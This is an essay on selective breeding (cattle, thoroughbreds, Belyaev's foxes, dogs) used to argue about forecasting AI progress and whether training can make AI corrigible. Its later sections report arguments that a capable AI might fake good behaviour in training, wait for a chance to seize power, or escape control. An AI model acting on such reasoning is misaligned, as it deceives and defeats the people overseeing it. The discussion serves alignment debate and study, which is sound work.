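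American evaluations already reduce a bull's score if his daughters are likely to be inbred, but they measure the expected inbreeding against a baseline, the breed average. When that baseline rose in 2025, the deduction for one well-known bull, Supersire, shrank from 441 to 310 lb of milk, although his expected future inbreeding had hardly changed. The reset did not alter how bulls compare with one another, but it made the breed's growing inbreeding less visible in any single bull's figures. Guinan recommends adding a direct penalty for high genomic inbreeding to the selection index.

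Holsteins still have plenty of useful genetic variation. In *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle*, Cole and Null calculated the genetic value of an animal that combined the best existing copy of each of the 29 ordinary chromosomes. For milk, it was 2.59 times that of the best Holstein on record. Combining the best variant at every marker gave 9.44 times the best Holstein's value, though no realistic programme could do this. Both figures assume that the estimated effects would keep adding up in cows far outside the present range, and neither accounts for the limits of a cow's body.

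Breeders cannot shorten the generation interval much further. Hoard's Dairyman's *Generation intervals in the age of genomics* reports that many bulls now become fathers at 1.5 years old, and that most Holstein bulls have mothers that had never calved before. Cole thinks that further reductions will require advanced laboratory techniques. In the earlier illustration, even a perfectly accurate DNA test would raise the yearly gain by only a third, from 0.62 to 0.82 σA.

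## Racehorses and the engines that replaced horses

Breeders have spent more than two centuries trying to make racehorses faster, with plenty of prize money as an incentive. Speed has improved little compared with the milk yield of cows or the weight of chickens, and some biologists think the thoroughbred has reached its limit. Meanwhile, trains and cars took over most of the work that horses used to do. Writers on AI have used this history to argue that a steady trend within one method is a poor guide to what comes next.

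### How much faster horses have become

The longest detailed record is British. In *Racehorses are getting faster*, Sharman and Wilson (2015) collected winning times from 2,243 elite flat races run between 1850 and 1996. They added more than 50,000 races of all classes from 1997 to 2012, and calculated the beaten horses' times from how far behind the winner they finished, for a total of 616,084 times from 70,388 horses. Their model accounted for the course, the softness of the ground, the number of runners, the timing method and each horse's age and sex. In the table, a furlong is an eighth of a mile.

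| Distance | Elite winners' speed, total gain 1850–2012 | Elite winners, gain per year 1997–2012 | All runners, gain per year 1997–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 furlongs | 12.9% | 0.110% | 0.090% |
| 10 furlongs | 10.6% | 0.020% | 0.065% |
| 17 furlongs | 9.7% | −0.009% | 0.034% |

Small percentage gains matter in racing. The improvement of 0.110 per cent a year at six furlongs cut the predicted winning time from 72.92 to 71.74 seconds in 15 years. The difference is more than seven horse lengths, and the average winning margin in these races was 1.28 lengths.

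Winners of elite races rapidly got faster from the late 1800s to 1910, hardly improved until about 1975, and then sped up again. Someone looking only at 1910 to 1975 could have concluded that horses had stopped improving, much as the Illinois maize lines seemed to stall in their tenth generation.

### Gains that came from riders and equipment

Most of the early, rapid fall in race times probably had little to do with breeding. Jockeys used to sit upright. In the late nineteenth century American riders began to crouch over short stirrups. British riders had taken up the style by 1897, and by 1910 it was universal. Blau (2009), in *The racehorse's debt to its jockey*, reports that race times had dropped by more than 5 per cent by 1910, and that they fell more in the first decade of the twentieth century than in the hundred years since.

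To find out why a jockey's crouch speeds up races, Thilo Pfau and colleagues at the Royal Veterinary College put sensors on three jockeys and five racehorses. *Jockey postures make things easier for horses and speed up races* (Yong, 2009) reports that less than 2 per cent of the horse's work goes into overcoming the extra drag of an upright rider, so streamlining explains little of the gain. A crouching jockey uses his legs as springs and stays almost level while the horse rises and falls beneath him, so the horse carries his weight without having to lift it at every stride.

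Yong puts the improvement in race times at 5 to 7 per cent over a few decades, which means speed rose by about 5.3 to 7.5 per cent. If the crouch caused all of that, breeding and everything else made elite winners only about 2 to 7 per cent faster between 1850 and 2012, depending on the distance. This estimate is rough because horses may also have improved genetically during those few decades, and the sensors measured modern rather than Victorian riders.

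Other changes can hide progress. Sharman and Wilson found that the average weight horses carried rose by about a fifth of a pound a year in elite races between 1997 and 2012, and by a quarter of a pound across all races. Extra weight slows horses. Wet tracks also slow them, as Legg, Gibson and Rogers (2026) confirmed with 200,601 race starts in *Race and Final-600 m Speed Response to Distance and Track Condition*. Differences in raw winning times between years therefore partly reflect the weather and the weights carried.

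Standardbreds have improved much more than thoroughbreds over the last half-century. They race at a trot or a pace (a gait in which the two legs on one side move together) while pulling a light cart. Thoroughbred Daily News' *Why Have Standardbreds Gotten Faster and Thoroughbreds Have Not?* (2022) gives their fastest mile as 1:55 in 1966 and 1:45 4/5 in 2022, which is nearly 9 per cent faster. The thoroughbred record for the mile, 1:32 1/5, had stood since 1968. Standardbred breeders think the horses themselves account for most of the change, but the carts also became lighter, and specialist drivers of around 140 lb replaced trainers who might weigh 200 lb. The breed also started from further behind, since people still used it for ordinary transport in the early 1900s.

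### Whether thoroughbreds have reached a limit

In 1988 Gaffney and Cunningham used racehorse ratings from the publisher Timeform to estimate that the genetic merit of thoroughbreds racing mainly in Britain and Ireland had risen by about 1 per cent a year from 1952 to 1977. That corresponds to roughly 0.1 per cent a year in speed, or 2.5 per cent over the period. But elite winning times had barely changed, so either something had hidden the genetic gain or the estimate was too high.

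The biologist Mark Denny treated the winning times as a reliable measure of speed. In *Limits to running speed in dogs, horses and humans* (2008), he fitted three statistical models to racing records and found a definable maximum speed for each species, with current records close to it. For thoroughbreds, he used the American Triple Crown races. Live Science's *Kentucky Derby Horses More Fragile, But Not Faster* reports that winning times levelled off in 1949 in the Kentucky Derby, 1971 in the Preakness and 1973 in the Belmont, and that Denny expected speeds to rise by at most another 0.5 to 1 per cent. He said such extrapolations need caution.

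British sprinters have since gained more than that, with the elite winners in the table becoming about 1.6 per cent faster at six furlongs between 1997 and 2012. But the Triple Crown races are all longer than nine furlongs, and at ten furlongs the British winners gained only about 0.3 per cent, which fits Denny's forecast. The two studies' figures differ less than their conclusions about whether thoroughbreds as a whole have stopped improving.

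In *Genetic improvement of speed across distance categories in thoroughbred racehorses*, Sharman and Wilson (2023) combined pedigrees with 692,534 race times from 76,960 horses to find out how much of the recent gain was genetic. They estimated each horse's breeding value for speed and tracked the average by birth year.

| Races | Heritability of speed | Genetic gain per year | Share of the total gain |
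|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint (5–7 furlongs) | 0.124 | 0.05% | 60% |
| Middle distance (8–12) | 0.122 | 0.04% | 55% |
| Long distance (14–20) | 0.074 | 0.006% | 17% |

In all three groups the trend was larger than drift could easily explain, so breeders are still producing faster horses. The long-distance figure is the least certain, because a second version of the model gave an estimate roughly twice as large.

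These heritabilities are far below the 0.39 to 0.76 that Gaffney and Cunningham reported for Timeform ratings. Part of the difference arises because a rating draws on several races, so luck affects it less than it affects one finishing time. Trainers may explain more. Well-bred horses tend to go to the best trainers, so a good sire's offspring resemble one another partly because they get the same good training. When Sharman and Wilson left the trainer out of their sprint model, the heritability doubled from 0.124 to 0.244. They think a similar error inflated the 1988 estimates. If so, genetic progress was slower than Gaffney and Cunningham believed, which would largely explain why winning times did not improve.

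A heritability of 0.12 still leaves room for faster gains, so the authors also asked how hard breeders were selecting. They rearranged the formula for gain per year:

i = yearly gain × L / (r × σA), where r = h × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)R))

Here L is the generation interval, n is the number of races per horse, and R is the repeatability, the share of the variation in speed that comes from lasting differences between horses. The value of r rises with n. Parents in the sprint data were 9.2 years old on average when their foals were born, and each horse had about six recorded races. The resulting selection intensity was 1.20, equivalent to breeding from the fastest 28 per cent. The equivalent was about the fastest 40 per cent for middle distances and more than 80 per cent for long distances. The calculation assumes that the breeder's equation holds exactly, but it suggests that hardly anyone is selecting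 for speed over long distances.

The rules and economics of racing make it hard to breed faster horses. Thoroughbreds must come from natural matings, so a stallion cannot sire thousands of offspring as a dairy bull can, and a mating with a leading stallion costs more than £100,000. Buyers pay for fashionable pedigrees, and few breeders use the statistical methods that are routine in cattle breeding. Jockeys ride to win, not to set records, so a tactically useful horse may be worth more than a slightly faster one.

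The flat trend in longer races is weak evidence of a selection limit, because British breeders may have turned to sprinters. Genes for sprint speed and long-distance speed overlap only partly (the genetic correlation is 0.47), so breeding faster sprinters brings limited gains over 17 furlongs. The thoroughbred's narrow ancestry does not establish a limit either, since useful genetic variation remains at every distance. But elite winners may be close to a physical limit at ten furlongs and beyond while ordinary runners catch up, which would also produce the pattern in the first table.

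Denny worried that breeders were producing more fragile horses instead of faster ones. Live Science cites 1.5 career-ending injuries for every 1,000 American starters, but one year's rate cannot show whether breeding has made horses more fragile. Sharman and Wilson say the idea that injuries hold back selection for speed is speculative, and they would like to see the genetic link between injury and speed measured.

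### A forecast that would have missed the engine

Horses entered the debate about AI through a comment on a published exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky. The commenter pointed out that people had spent enormous sums over thousands of years on breeding fast horses. Someone who used that record to forecast the future of war or transport would have predicted steady gains that tail off near a biological limit. The forecast might have been right about horses, but it would have been useless for predicting war or transport, because cars and aircraft did not come from horse breeding. In the same way, steady progress with today's AI methods might be a poor guide to what a better method, not yet found, could do.

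According to the comment, horses have become at least 25 per cent faster since the mid-1800s. The British figures are 10 to 13 per cent, and much of that gain is due to the jockeys. The argument is even stronger if horses improved slowly, so this mistake doesn't weaken it.

Christiano replied that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one and overtakes it gradually, and that there were many bad cars before there were good ones. The history of engines mostly supports him. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before they pulled passenger trains. Nicolas Cugnot's steam carriage of about 1770 moved at walking pace. In 1829 Stephenson's locomotive *Rocket* reached about 30 miles an hour. That was a little slower than an elite racehorse in 1850, which averaged about 33 over six furlongs but could not keep that up for long. Karl Benz's first car, in the 1880s,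 reached only about 10 miles an hour.

A simple calculation shows what a takeover of this kind looks like. Suppose horses run at 35 miles an hour and improve by 0.08 per cent a year, while engines start at 10 miles an hour and improve by 5 per cent a year. The engines draw level after:

t = ln(35/10) / ln(1.05/1.0008) ≈ 26 years

When the engine catches up with the horse, both are going at nearly 36 miles an hour, so the top speed available to a traveller doesn't jump but starts to rise faster. Twenty years later the engine reaches about 94 miles an hour, but a forecaster who had extended the horse trend would still expect 36. The forecast can therefore fail badly without a sudden jump in speed.

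Speed would jump if something kept engines out of use until they were already much better than horses. If the hypothetical engines had needed rails that nobody laid until year 46, speed would have gone from 36 to 94 at once. Something like this did happen locally, where journey times from a town served by stagecoaches could fall by half or more when the railway opened, after locomotives had been improving elsewhere for years. Across a whole country, these sudden changes came at different times and added up to a gradual one. Horses stayed busy for decades after the first railways, because people and goods still had to get to the station.

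AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate, so whatever replaces a nearly flat trend looks sudden. In the example, the engine's first year in the lead adds about 5 per cent to the top speed, which would have taken horses about 60 years. That counts as a fairly large jump, although the engine improved no faster that year than in any other.

Other participants in the discussion replied to Christiano that a bad early version is little help to a forecaster. People invest little in a method while it is worse than the alternative, so it can improve very fast once they switch. There are also many unpromising inventions at any time, and someone with money in horses in 1890 could not have learned from the horse trend which of them to worry about. This is a fair objection to forecasting from the horse trend, but it does not show that engines overtook horses suddenly.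 Whether a switch of investment makes progress abrupt depends on how quickly people can build factories, lay rails and train engineers.

Until engines overtook horses, the fastest way to travel overland was on a horse, so a record of how fast people could travel by any means would have looked the same as a record of how fast horses could run. A forecaster would have done better to measure engines while they were still slower than horses, and to ask how fast they were improving and what they still needed before people could use them.

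## Foxes and dogs bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for friendliness to people. He wanted to change the animals' character, whereas most breeders want more of a product such as milk or meat. His experiment therefore bears on whether developers can train an AI to be friendly and to accept correction. Dogs are the other common example in that debate. They have lived with people for thousands of years, but nobody measured how they first became tame.

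### How the foxes became tame

Darwin had noticed that many kinds of domestic animal share features seldom seen in wild ones, such as floppy ears. Belyaev was testing the idea that nobody had needed to select for each of these, because selection for tameness changed the body too. He thought such selection altered the hormones and brain chemistry behind behaviour, and that these also guide an animal's growth.

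Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes the first 40 years of the experiment, which she led after Belyaev's death in 1985. He started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. From the age of one month, each pup takes a monthly test in which an experimenter offers it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The pup takes the test once in a cage and once in an enclosure with other pups, where it can approach the person or ignore them. At seven or eight months, the researchers put each fox in a class:

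- Class III foxes run away from people, or bite when someone handles them.
- Class II foxes let people handle them but show no friendliness.
- Class I foxes wag their tails and whine at people.
- Class IE foxes, the "domesticated elite", whimper for attention and lick people as dogs do. The researchers added this class in the sixth generation.

By the 1990s the researchers were breeding from only 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. They did not train the foxes, and they kept most of them in cages with only brief human contact, so that differences in tameness would come mainly from inheritance. In the early 1960s they gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between calm and hostile vixens. From this work they estimated that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people.

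Elite foxes made up 18 per cent of pups by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the 1990s, after 30 to 35 generations. If friendliness follows a bell curve and a pup counts as elite above some fixed level, these percentages give a rough estimate of how fast average friendliness rose. It rose by at least 1.4 standard deviations in the first ten generations if fewer than one founder in a hundred would have qualified as elite. It then rose by about half a standard deviation in the next ten generations, and by 0.9 to 1.2 in the 10 to 15 after that.

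On this reading, foxes that fit none of the researchers' categories could appear in the sixth generation without any jump in the underlying trait, because a gradual rise in its average would eventually push some pups past a threshold.

The later gains were also much smaller than the breeder's equation predicts. Keeping the best 4 or 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females gives an average selection intensity of about 1.75. With a heritability of 0.35, friendliness should have risen by about 0.6 standard deviations a generation, but after the tenth generation it rose at roughly a tenth to a fifth of that rate. One likely reason is that the researchers regularly added ordinary farm foxes to limit inbreeding, which would have brought back genes for fear. They also had no class above elite to separate the best elite foxes from the rest, and they may have selected less strictly in the early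 decades.

### What selection changed besides behaviour

Breeding foxes for tameness also changed traits that nobody had selected for. Tame pups open their eyes a day earlier than other farm fox pups and start to fear unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later instead of at about six, so they have more time to get used to people. After 12 generations, the resting level of corticosteroids (stress hormones) in the tame foxes' blood was slightly more than half that of a control group, and by generations 28 to 30 it had halved again. Their brains also contained more serotonin, a chemical that inhibits aggression.

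The tame foxes matured about a month earlier than other foxes and averaged one more pup per litter. Trut's group had also expected them to breed twice a year, as dogs can, but only a few vixens mated out of season, and in 40 years none of the resulting pups survived to adulthood. Fur farmers had already tried for decades to get two litters a year. Trut attributes the failure to foxes having little or no genetic variation in when they breed, whereas they varied a good deal in how they reacted to a human hand.

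The foxes were friendly to people but not gentle in general. When researchers tested pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention.

The institute also kept two other populations for comparison. *Red fox genome assembly identifies genomic regions associated with tame and aggressive behaviours* (Kukekova, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers began breeding a separate line for aggression towards people in the late 1960s and continued for more than 40 generations. The third population consisted of ordinary farm foxes, which were not bred for behaviour. Kukekova's group compared DNA from all three and found 103 regions of the genome that had either lost variation in one population or come to differ between populations. The tamest foxes carried a version of one gene, SorCS1, that the aggressive foxes lacked, but according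 to the University of Illinois, where Kukekova works, tameness does not depend on a single gene.

The aggressive line makes the evidence that breeding produced the tameness much stronger. If cage life or better food had calmed the tame foxes, it should have calmed the aggressive ones too. The aggressive line also shows that selective breeding has no built-in tendency to produce friendly animals, because the same institute bred hostile foxes from the same species by choosing hostile parents.

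### The foxes' Canadian ancestors

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the foxes in Belyaev's experiment to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeders first got foxes to reproduce in captivity in the 1880s. Leo Frank, a fur-trade promoter, supplied 65 pairs to the Soviet Union in 1928. Geneticists examined mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, in 24 of the experiment's foxes, and all 24 matched Canadian foxes. Popular accounts often say instead that Belyaev turned wild foxes into something like dogs in ten generations.

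The Canadian foxes were already unusually friendly, and a photograph from 1922 shows Frank holding one in his arms. Lord and colleagues found no record that the farmers deliberately selected for friendliness, but breeders of the time thought that docile foxes had more young. This is close to what Darwin called unconscious selection. Belyaev then chose especially calm foxes as founders. Lord and colleagues conclude that he was selecting on existing differences, which would explain why the foxes changed so quickly.

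They also question Belyaev's theory about the other traits. They argue that a trait counts as a by-product of tameness only if it appears or spreads when selection for tameness begins, is significantly more common in the selected animals, and is more common in the tamest individuals within that group. None of the traits met all three criteria.

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Already present on Prince Edward Island |
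|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes; farmers bred for them |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

White patches and curled tails were clearly more common in the selected foxes. But both populations were small, so Lord and colleagues think chance could account for even large differences between them. Trut had ruled out inbreeding as an explanation because she estimated the foxes' inbreeding coefficients at only 0.02 to 0.07. If she counted from Belyaev's founders, those figures leave out two earlier occasions when a few animals started a population, once on Prince Edward Island and again when foxes went to the Soviet Union. Nobody has reported whether the tamest foxes are the ones with white patches. The researchers knew Belyaev's theory and could see the foxes' coats and tails while scoring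 behaviour, so they may have unintentionally favoured some animals.

Trut disputes part of this. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story we thought* reports her reply that less than 10 per cent of the fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. Both positions can be true, because selection needs only a few calm foxes to start from. The Canadian origin is no longer much in dispute. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (2024), co-written by Trut and Kukekova, also traces captive breeding to Atlantic Canada.

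Other researchers accepted the history but not the wider conclusion. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, calls the three tests too restrictive because they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord and colleagues' claims about the foxes are well supported, but they have shown only that the evidence for Belyaev's theory is poor, so the theory could still be true.

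The change in temperament is much better established than the changes in coats and tails. But the foxes' Canadian history affects what we can conclude from that change, because the experiment began with a population that had lived on farms for some 70 years, and some of the foxes already behaved roughly as Belyaev wanted.

Truly wild animals were harder to breed for tameness. Trut's group caught 50 river otters, but only eight, the less defensive ones, contributed to the next generation. According to Lord and colleagues, Belyaev's group eventually gave up on otters because so few bred in captivity.

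### How much a dog's breed predicts

*Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (Morrill, Hekman and colleagues, 2022) found that breed explained only 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs, although most of the behavioural traits had a heritability above 25 per cent. The study surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs and analysed the DNA of 2,155. Its results weaken the common belief that dog breeds prove breeders can produce whatever temperament they like.

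When breed explains nine per cent of the variance in a trait, breed averages typically differ from the overall average by about 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose one breed is on average 0.3 standard deviations friendlier than another, and we pick a dog at random from each. Guessing that the dog from the friendlier breed is the friendlier dog will be right about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing without knowing the breeds.

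Border collies, for example, differed from the average dog in biddability (how readily a dog takes direction). But Morrill and colleagues found that individual collies varied widely, and that border collie ancestry had only a small genetic effect on biddability in mixed-breed dogs. Breed was even less useful for predicting aggression. According to the National Canine Research Council's summary of the study, genetics explained almost none of the variation in how easily dogs became aggressive, too little to help predict an individual dog's behavior.

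These results are consistent with selection on behaviour working in dogs. If a trait has a heritability of 0.25 and a breeder keeps the friendliest tenth of each sex, the breeder's equation predicts a gain of about 0.44 standard deviations in one generation. That is more than the typical difference between a breed and the average dog. Breeds probably differ so little in behaviour because most breeders have not selected hard for it. Morrill and colleagues think that modern breeds differ mainly in looks, and that behaviours such as retrieving and pointing are much older than the breeds. Lord and colleagues mention that dog breeders who did select on behaviour, starting with nervous dogs, saw a change within three generations.

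A breed's reputation is a poor guide to what its breeders selected for. Similarly, an AI company's description of its model as friendly is informative only if the company measured friendliness and trained on the measurements.

### Christiano's argument from docility

Christiano first compared AI training to breeding for docility in 2018, in a debate with Yudkowsky about whether training could make a powerful AI corrigible. A corrigible AI lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. Yudkowsky had drawn the comparison with natural selection, and Christiano gave three reasons why developers should do better than evolution did:

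1. Natural selection made no attempt to produce a goal that would hold up in new circumstances. Developers can train an AI on cases where the goal they want conflicts with other likely goals, or where the AI seems to be unobserved.
2. Developers can use an AI nearly as capable as the new one to supervise its training, so there need never be a huge gap between the supervisor and the system under supervision.
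3. Docility is an easier target than a precise and complicated value. Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance that people could already breed "a race of docile superhumans" using basic methods.

He returned to the idea in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He wrote that if people had actively bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, humans would quite likely have both traits across the range of behaviour we see today. He added that if the smartest of the currently friendly humans ran the breeding carefully and continuously, it would plausibly not fail until humans were far more capable than they are now.

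The argument is tentative, and Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without defending them. He agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity, but he uses breeding to argue that the comparison with natural selection does not justify confidence that training will fail.

The foxes support his third reason fairly well. Belyaev's group found docility easy to breed for, using a simple test and without knowing which genes they were selecting. Breeding twice a year sounds no more complicated, but it was harder to select for because the foxes hardly varied in it. Docility was easy partly because some foxes were already docile. A breeder who wanted a trait that no fox had to any degree would have had to wait for a mutation.

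The experiment is less informative about supervision. Belyaev's team remained far more intelligent than the foxes because they did not select for intelligence. In Christiano's version, each generation of friendly humans chooses the parents of a slightly more capable generation. The fox experiment would have matched this if the tamest foxes had chosen which pups would breed.

Yudkowsky rejected this step in 2018. He argued that a person of average intelligence could not build a reliably friendly person of much higher intelligence, even with a thousand years, and that a long chain of small steps would not avoid the problem. Christiano replied that people can find methods that keep working as systems grow, much as a cryptographer can make a code harder to break by using a longer key.

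The care of the overseers matters because small risks compound over many handovers. If each handover to a more capable generation has a 1 per cent chance of letting a serious flaw through, there is a 61 per cent chance that none gets through in 50 handovers. If the risk is 5 per cent each time, that chance falls to 8 per cent. The results could be better than this if overseers catch old flaws later, or worse because a flawed generation would be choosing the next one. As the aggressive foxes show, such a process passes on whatever the people in charge select for.

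### Whether docility is the same as deference

Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that training would be unlikely to find corrigibility. He thought there was probably a fairly simple idea at its core, but that deference is an "anti-natural" shape for a mind, because almost any way of thinking about how to achieve a goal also leads to the conclusion that one should not let others get in the way.

To explain this, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that sincerely believes 51 is prime. Such a mind may be possible, but the belief conflicts with the rest of arithmetic, since 51 is 3 times 17. The mind would have to keep the false belief without letting it spoil its other reasoning. Training on examples of how people think such a mind would behave would be unlikely to produce one. Yudkowsky expected deference to be similar. A person of ordinary intelligence might be able to defer to an alien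 whose values they found horrible. But if that person became much more intelligent and began to rewrite their own mind, they would work out what their other beliefs implied, and those beliefs would not imply deference.

Foxes don't examine their own motives or redesign their minds, so breeding them for tameness, however successful, can't show whether tameness would survive that kind of reflection.

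The fox test also measures something narrower than corrigibility. In the filmed version that the University of Illinois describes, a handler stands by the cage for a minute, holds the door open for a minute, reaches towards the fox for a minute, then shuts the door and stays for another minute. The tamest foxes are still clamouring for attention in the last minute, which is good evidence that they want human company. The snarling pups wanted it so much that they fought over it. But the handler never asks the fox to give up something it wants, as people do when they correct or switch off an AI.

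Biddability in dogs is closer to corrigibility than tameness is, because a biddable dog does what people tell it to do. Border collies vary widely in biddability, even though the breed is famous for working under instruction.

A friendly score would be much weaker evidence of a sufficiently capable AI's motives than it is of a fox's. Elite pups behave in a friendly way before they are a month old, when they have no idea that their behaviour will decide whether they breed. But a sufficiently capable AI might know that it is in training. Christiano accepts that, at some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training, because doing so helps them keep their influence.

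### The defence from dogs

One writer on AI alignment has since used dogs to defend the breeding comparison more fully. The writer argues that critics are wrong to fault animals for not trying to spread their genes in every possible setting, because breeders never required that. Dogs adapted to the surroundings people gave them. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands, lower levels of stress hormone and a stronger oxytocin response to human faces. Developers likewise choose the texts and tasks that shape an AI, so the writer thinks it should be judged on how well it behaves in the settings they chose.

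The hormonal claims resemble what Trut measured in foxes, where the controls make the link to selection much clearer. The writer who makes these claims also says that attacks on people come mostly from breeds that people selected for aggression. That fits badly with the finding that breed hardly predicts aggression in individual dogs, although owner surveys may miss rare, serious attacks. The choice of dogs as an example is also selective, since people tend to choose a species that they domesticated successfully and seldom mention Belyaev's otters.

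The writer also concedes that a disposition that makes a good pet would not necessarily make a good ruler. A superintelligent dog might love human company and still decide to replace us with owners who would play with it more.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that developers have other advantages over evolution. He was reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which uses human evolution to argue that training gives an AI unpredictable goals. Developers can watch an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can shape its mind in finer detail than evolution can by selecting among random genomes. They can use tools that partly reveal its inner workings, and they can train against any general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded.

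Belyaev's group had some of the advantages MacAskill lists. They tested foxes in two settings and measured their hormones, although they selected only on behaviour. Their success suggests that breeders can do well with far fewer advantages than he lists, at least when the animal is simple and has no reason to deceive them.

The researcher Jeremy Gillen objected that MacAskill was answering a weaker argument than the one in the book. According to Gillen, the main concern in the book is problems that appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. Watching an AI in many situations would not necessarily reveal these problems in time. No fox or dog has done either, so animal breeding gives no direct evidence about how common such problems are.

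### Traits nobody was watching

Duncan Sabien, who works at the institute led by Yudkowsky and Soares, gave a different answer to the breeding comparison, speaking mainly for himself. He used the example of tigers, which are bright orange to human eyes but hidden from deer, because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Natural selection favoured tigers that their prey could not see, while their colour as humans see it was free to change. Sabien argued that developers will likewise get what they select for only in the respects they measure.

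He also thought that dogs make selection look safer than it is. A breeder starts with a dog, whose body and instincts are already known and can vary only so much. Even so, breeders who wanted bulldogs and pugs got animals that struggle to breathe. Modern AI systems have no such familiar starting point, so he expected many more surprises from them.

The foxes support the first of these points, whichever side is right about Belyaev's theory. White patches became about 12 times as common in the selected foxes as in the unselected ones, though nobody was selecting for them. The change may have been a correlated response to selection for tameness, or the trait may have drifted by chance, but the breeders did not control it in either case.

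But the unexpected changes were small. Most of the novel traits had already appeared on Canadian farms, and they stayed uncommon even in the selected population. Evidence from other animals is similar. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of animals kept for fur, describes domestication as changing how easily an animal reacts but not the basic behaviour of its species. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of people, the birds became calmer and more sociable but were still just as keen to perch and dust-bathe.

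This supports Sabien's second point, because it suggests that much of the result came from traits the starting animal already had. Belyaev's group worked with social mammals whose young already formed bonds, and their selection delayed the age at which fear set in. The foxes kept other drives that had not been selected for, but people already knew about those drives and could live with them.

How much AI training differs from dog breeding depends on what the training starts from. Sabien treats a network as nearly unconstrained, but Christiano thinks it plausible that AI systems will learn much of how to think by predicting humans. If so, a model trained on a vast amount of human writing is also a starting point with known features, though people have had far less time to learn about it than about dogs. Another participant in the discussion argued that training favours simple solutions, which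 would further narrow the range of surprises. Breeding records cannot test either claim.

### A change of circumstances that nobody can test

A commenter in the discussion that Gillen started raised another objection. Humans acquired their desires in small groups with few options, then built a technological world full of new ways to satisfy them. An AI could go through a similar change if it went from answering questions to having a real chance of taking power. The commenter argued that the comparison with breeding leaves this out because domestic animals never get such a chance.

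Developers also could not properly test the change in advance. They might give an AI a little more power at a time, but the commenter compared this to testing a rebellious general by giving him one battalion after another. The general would have good reason to wait until he had enough troops to rebel. Developers might instead stage a false opportunity, but a capable AI might not believe it.

Christiano doesn't think any foreseeable way of building AI requires a drastic leap from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training as ability gradually rises. Belyaev's group similarly tested each new generation before breeding from it. But an AI's opportunities may not grow as smoothly as its abilities. A model could become slightly more capable each month and still suddenly get its first real chance to escape control.

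The foxes did face some conditions that nobody had selected them for. Trut and others raised a few pups in homes and laboratories instead of cages, and found them good-tempered, "as devoted as dogs but as independent as cats". Their tameness therefore carried over to a very different way of life, though this evidence comes from only a few foxes, judged by people who were fond of them.

Over the years, several tame foxes escaped from the farm and stayed away for days, but all came back. This is the closest the experiment came to testing what the animals would do without human control. Trut thinks they probably could not have survived in the wild, so they may have returned because they were hungry rather than because they were attached to people. Only a fox that returned out of hunger would stay away if it learned to hunt.

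## A neural network trained by gradient descent

Breeders choose among differences that arose by chance, while gradient descent calculates how to change every weight. But the equation for one generation of selection has almost the same form as the equation for one step of training. Researchers have also trained neural networks by mutation and selection, without gradients, and their results help show how much less efficient random changes are than calculated ones.

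### One generation beside one gradient step

Selection can move a population uphill even though mutations have no aim. Imagine a flock in which a third of the sheep weigh 90 units, a third 100 and a third 110. Relative to the flock average, the three groups leave 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 offspring. If lambs grow to exactly their parents' weight, the next generation averages:

(90 × 0.9 + 100 × 1.0 + 110 × 1.1) / 3 = 100.67

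The gain of 0.67 is the variance in weight, 66.7, multiplied by the slope of relative fitness, 0.01 per unit of weight. A steeper slope or a flock that varied more in weight would give a larger gain.

Lande's equation, named after the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande, does the same for several traits at once and counts only the variation that parents pass on:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's mean. β lists the slope of the logarithm of the population's mean fitness with respect to each trait's mean. G is a matrix with the traits' additive genetic variances on its diagonal and the genetic covariances between them elsewhere. With a single trait, the equation becomes the breeder's equation.

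In the sheep example from the section on forecasting, the genetic variance was 40 for weight and 9 for fertility, and the covariance was −5.7. Breeding from the heaviest tenth gives a slope of 0.1755 for weight. The slope for fertility is 0, because the breeder ignores it:

change in weight = 40 × 0.1755 + (−5.7) × 0 = 7.0

change in fertility = (−5.7) × 0.1755 + 9 × 0 = −1.0

Steepest ascent would change only the flock's weight, but G includes a genetic covariance between weight and fertility, so fertility falls too. A lack of variation can prevent a change altogether. Belyaev's foxes varied so little in when they bred that selection could not give them a second litter each year.

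The equation for a step of gradient descent, with all the weights together, is:

Δθ = −η∇L

θ is the list of weights, ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, and η is the learning rate. The minus sign is there because developers want the loss to fall, whereas selection raises fitness. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits both equations into one formula, in which a matrix multiplies a slope. For a population, the matrix holds the variances and covariances of its traits. For plain gradient descent, it holds the same number, η, for every weight and no covariances, so the step follows the slope exactly. Some popular training methods, such as Adam, adjust the step size separately for each weight.

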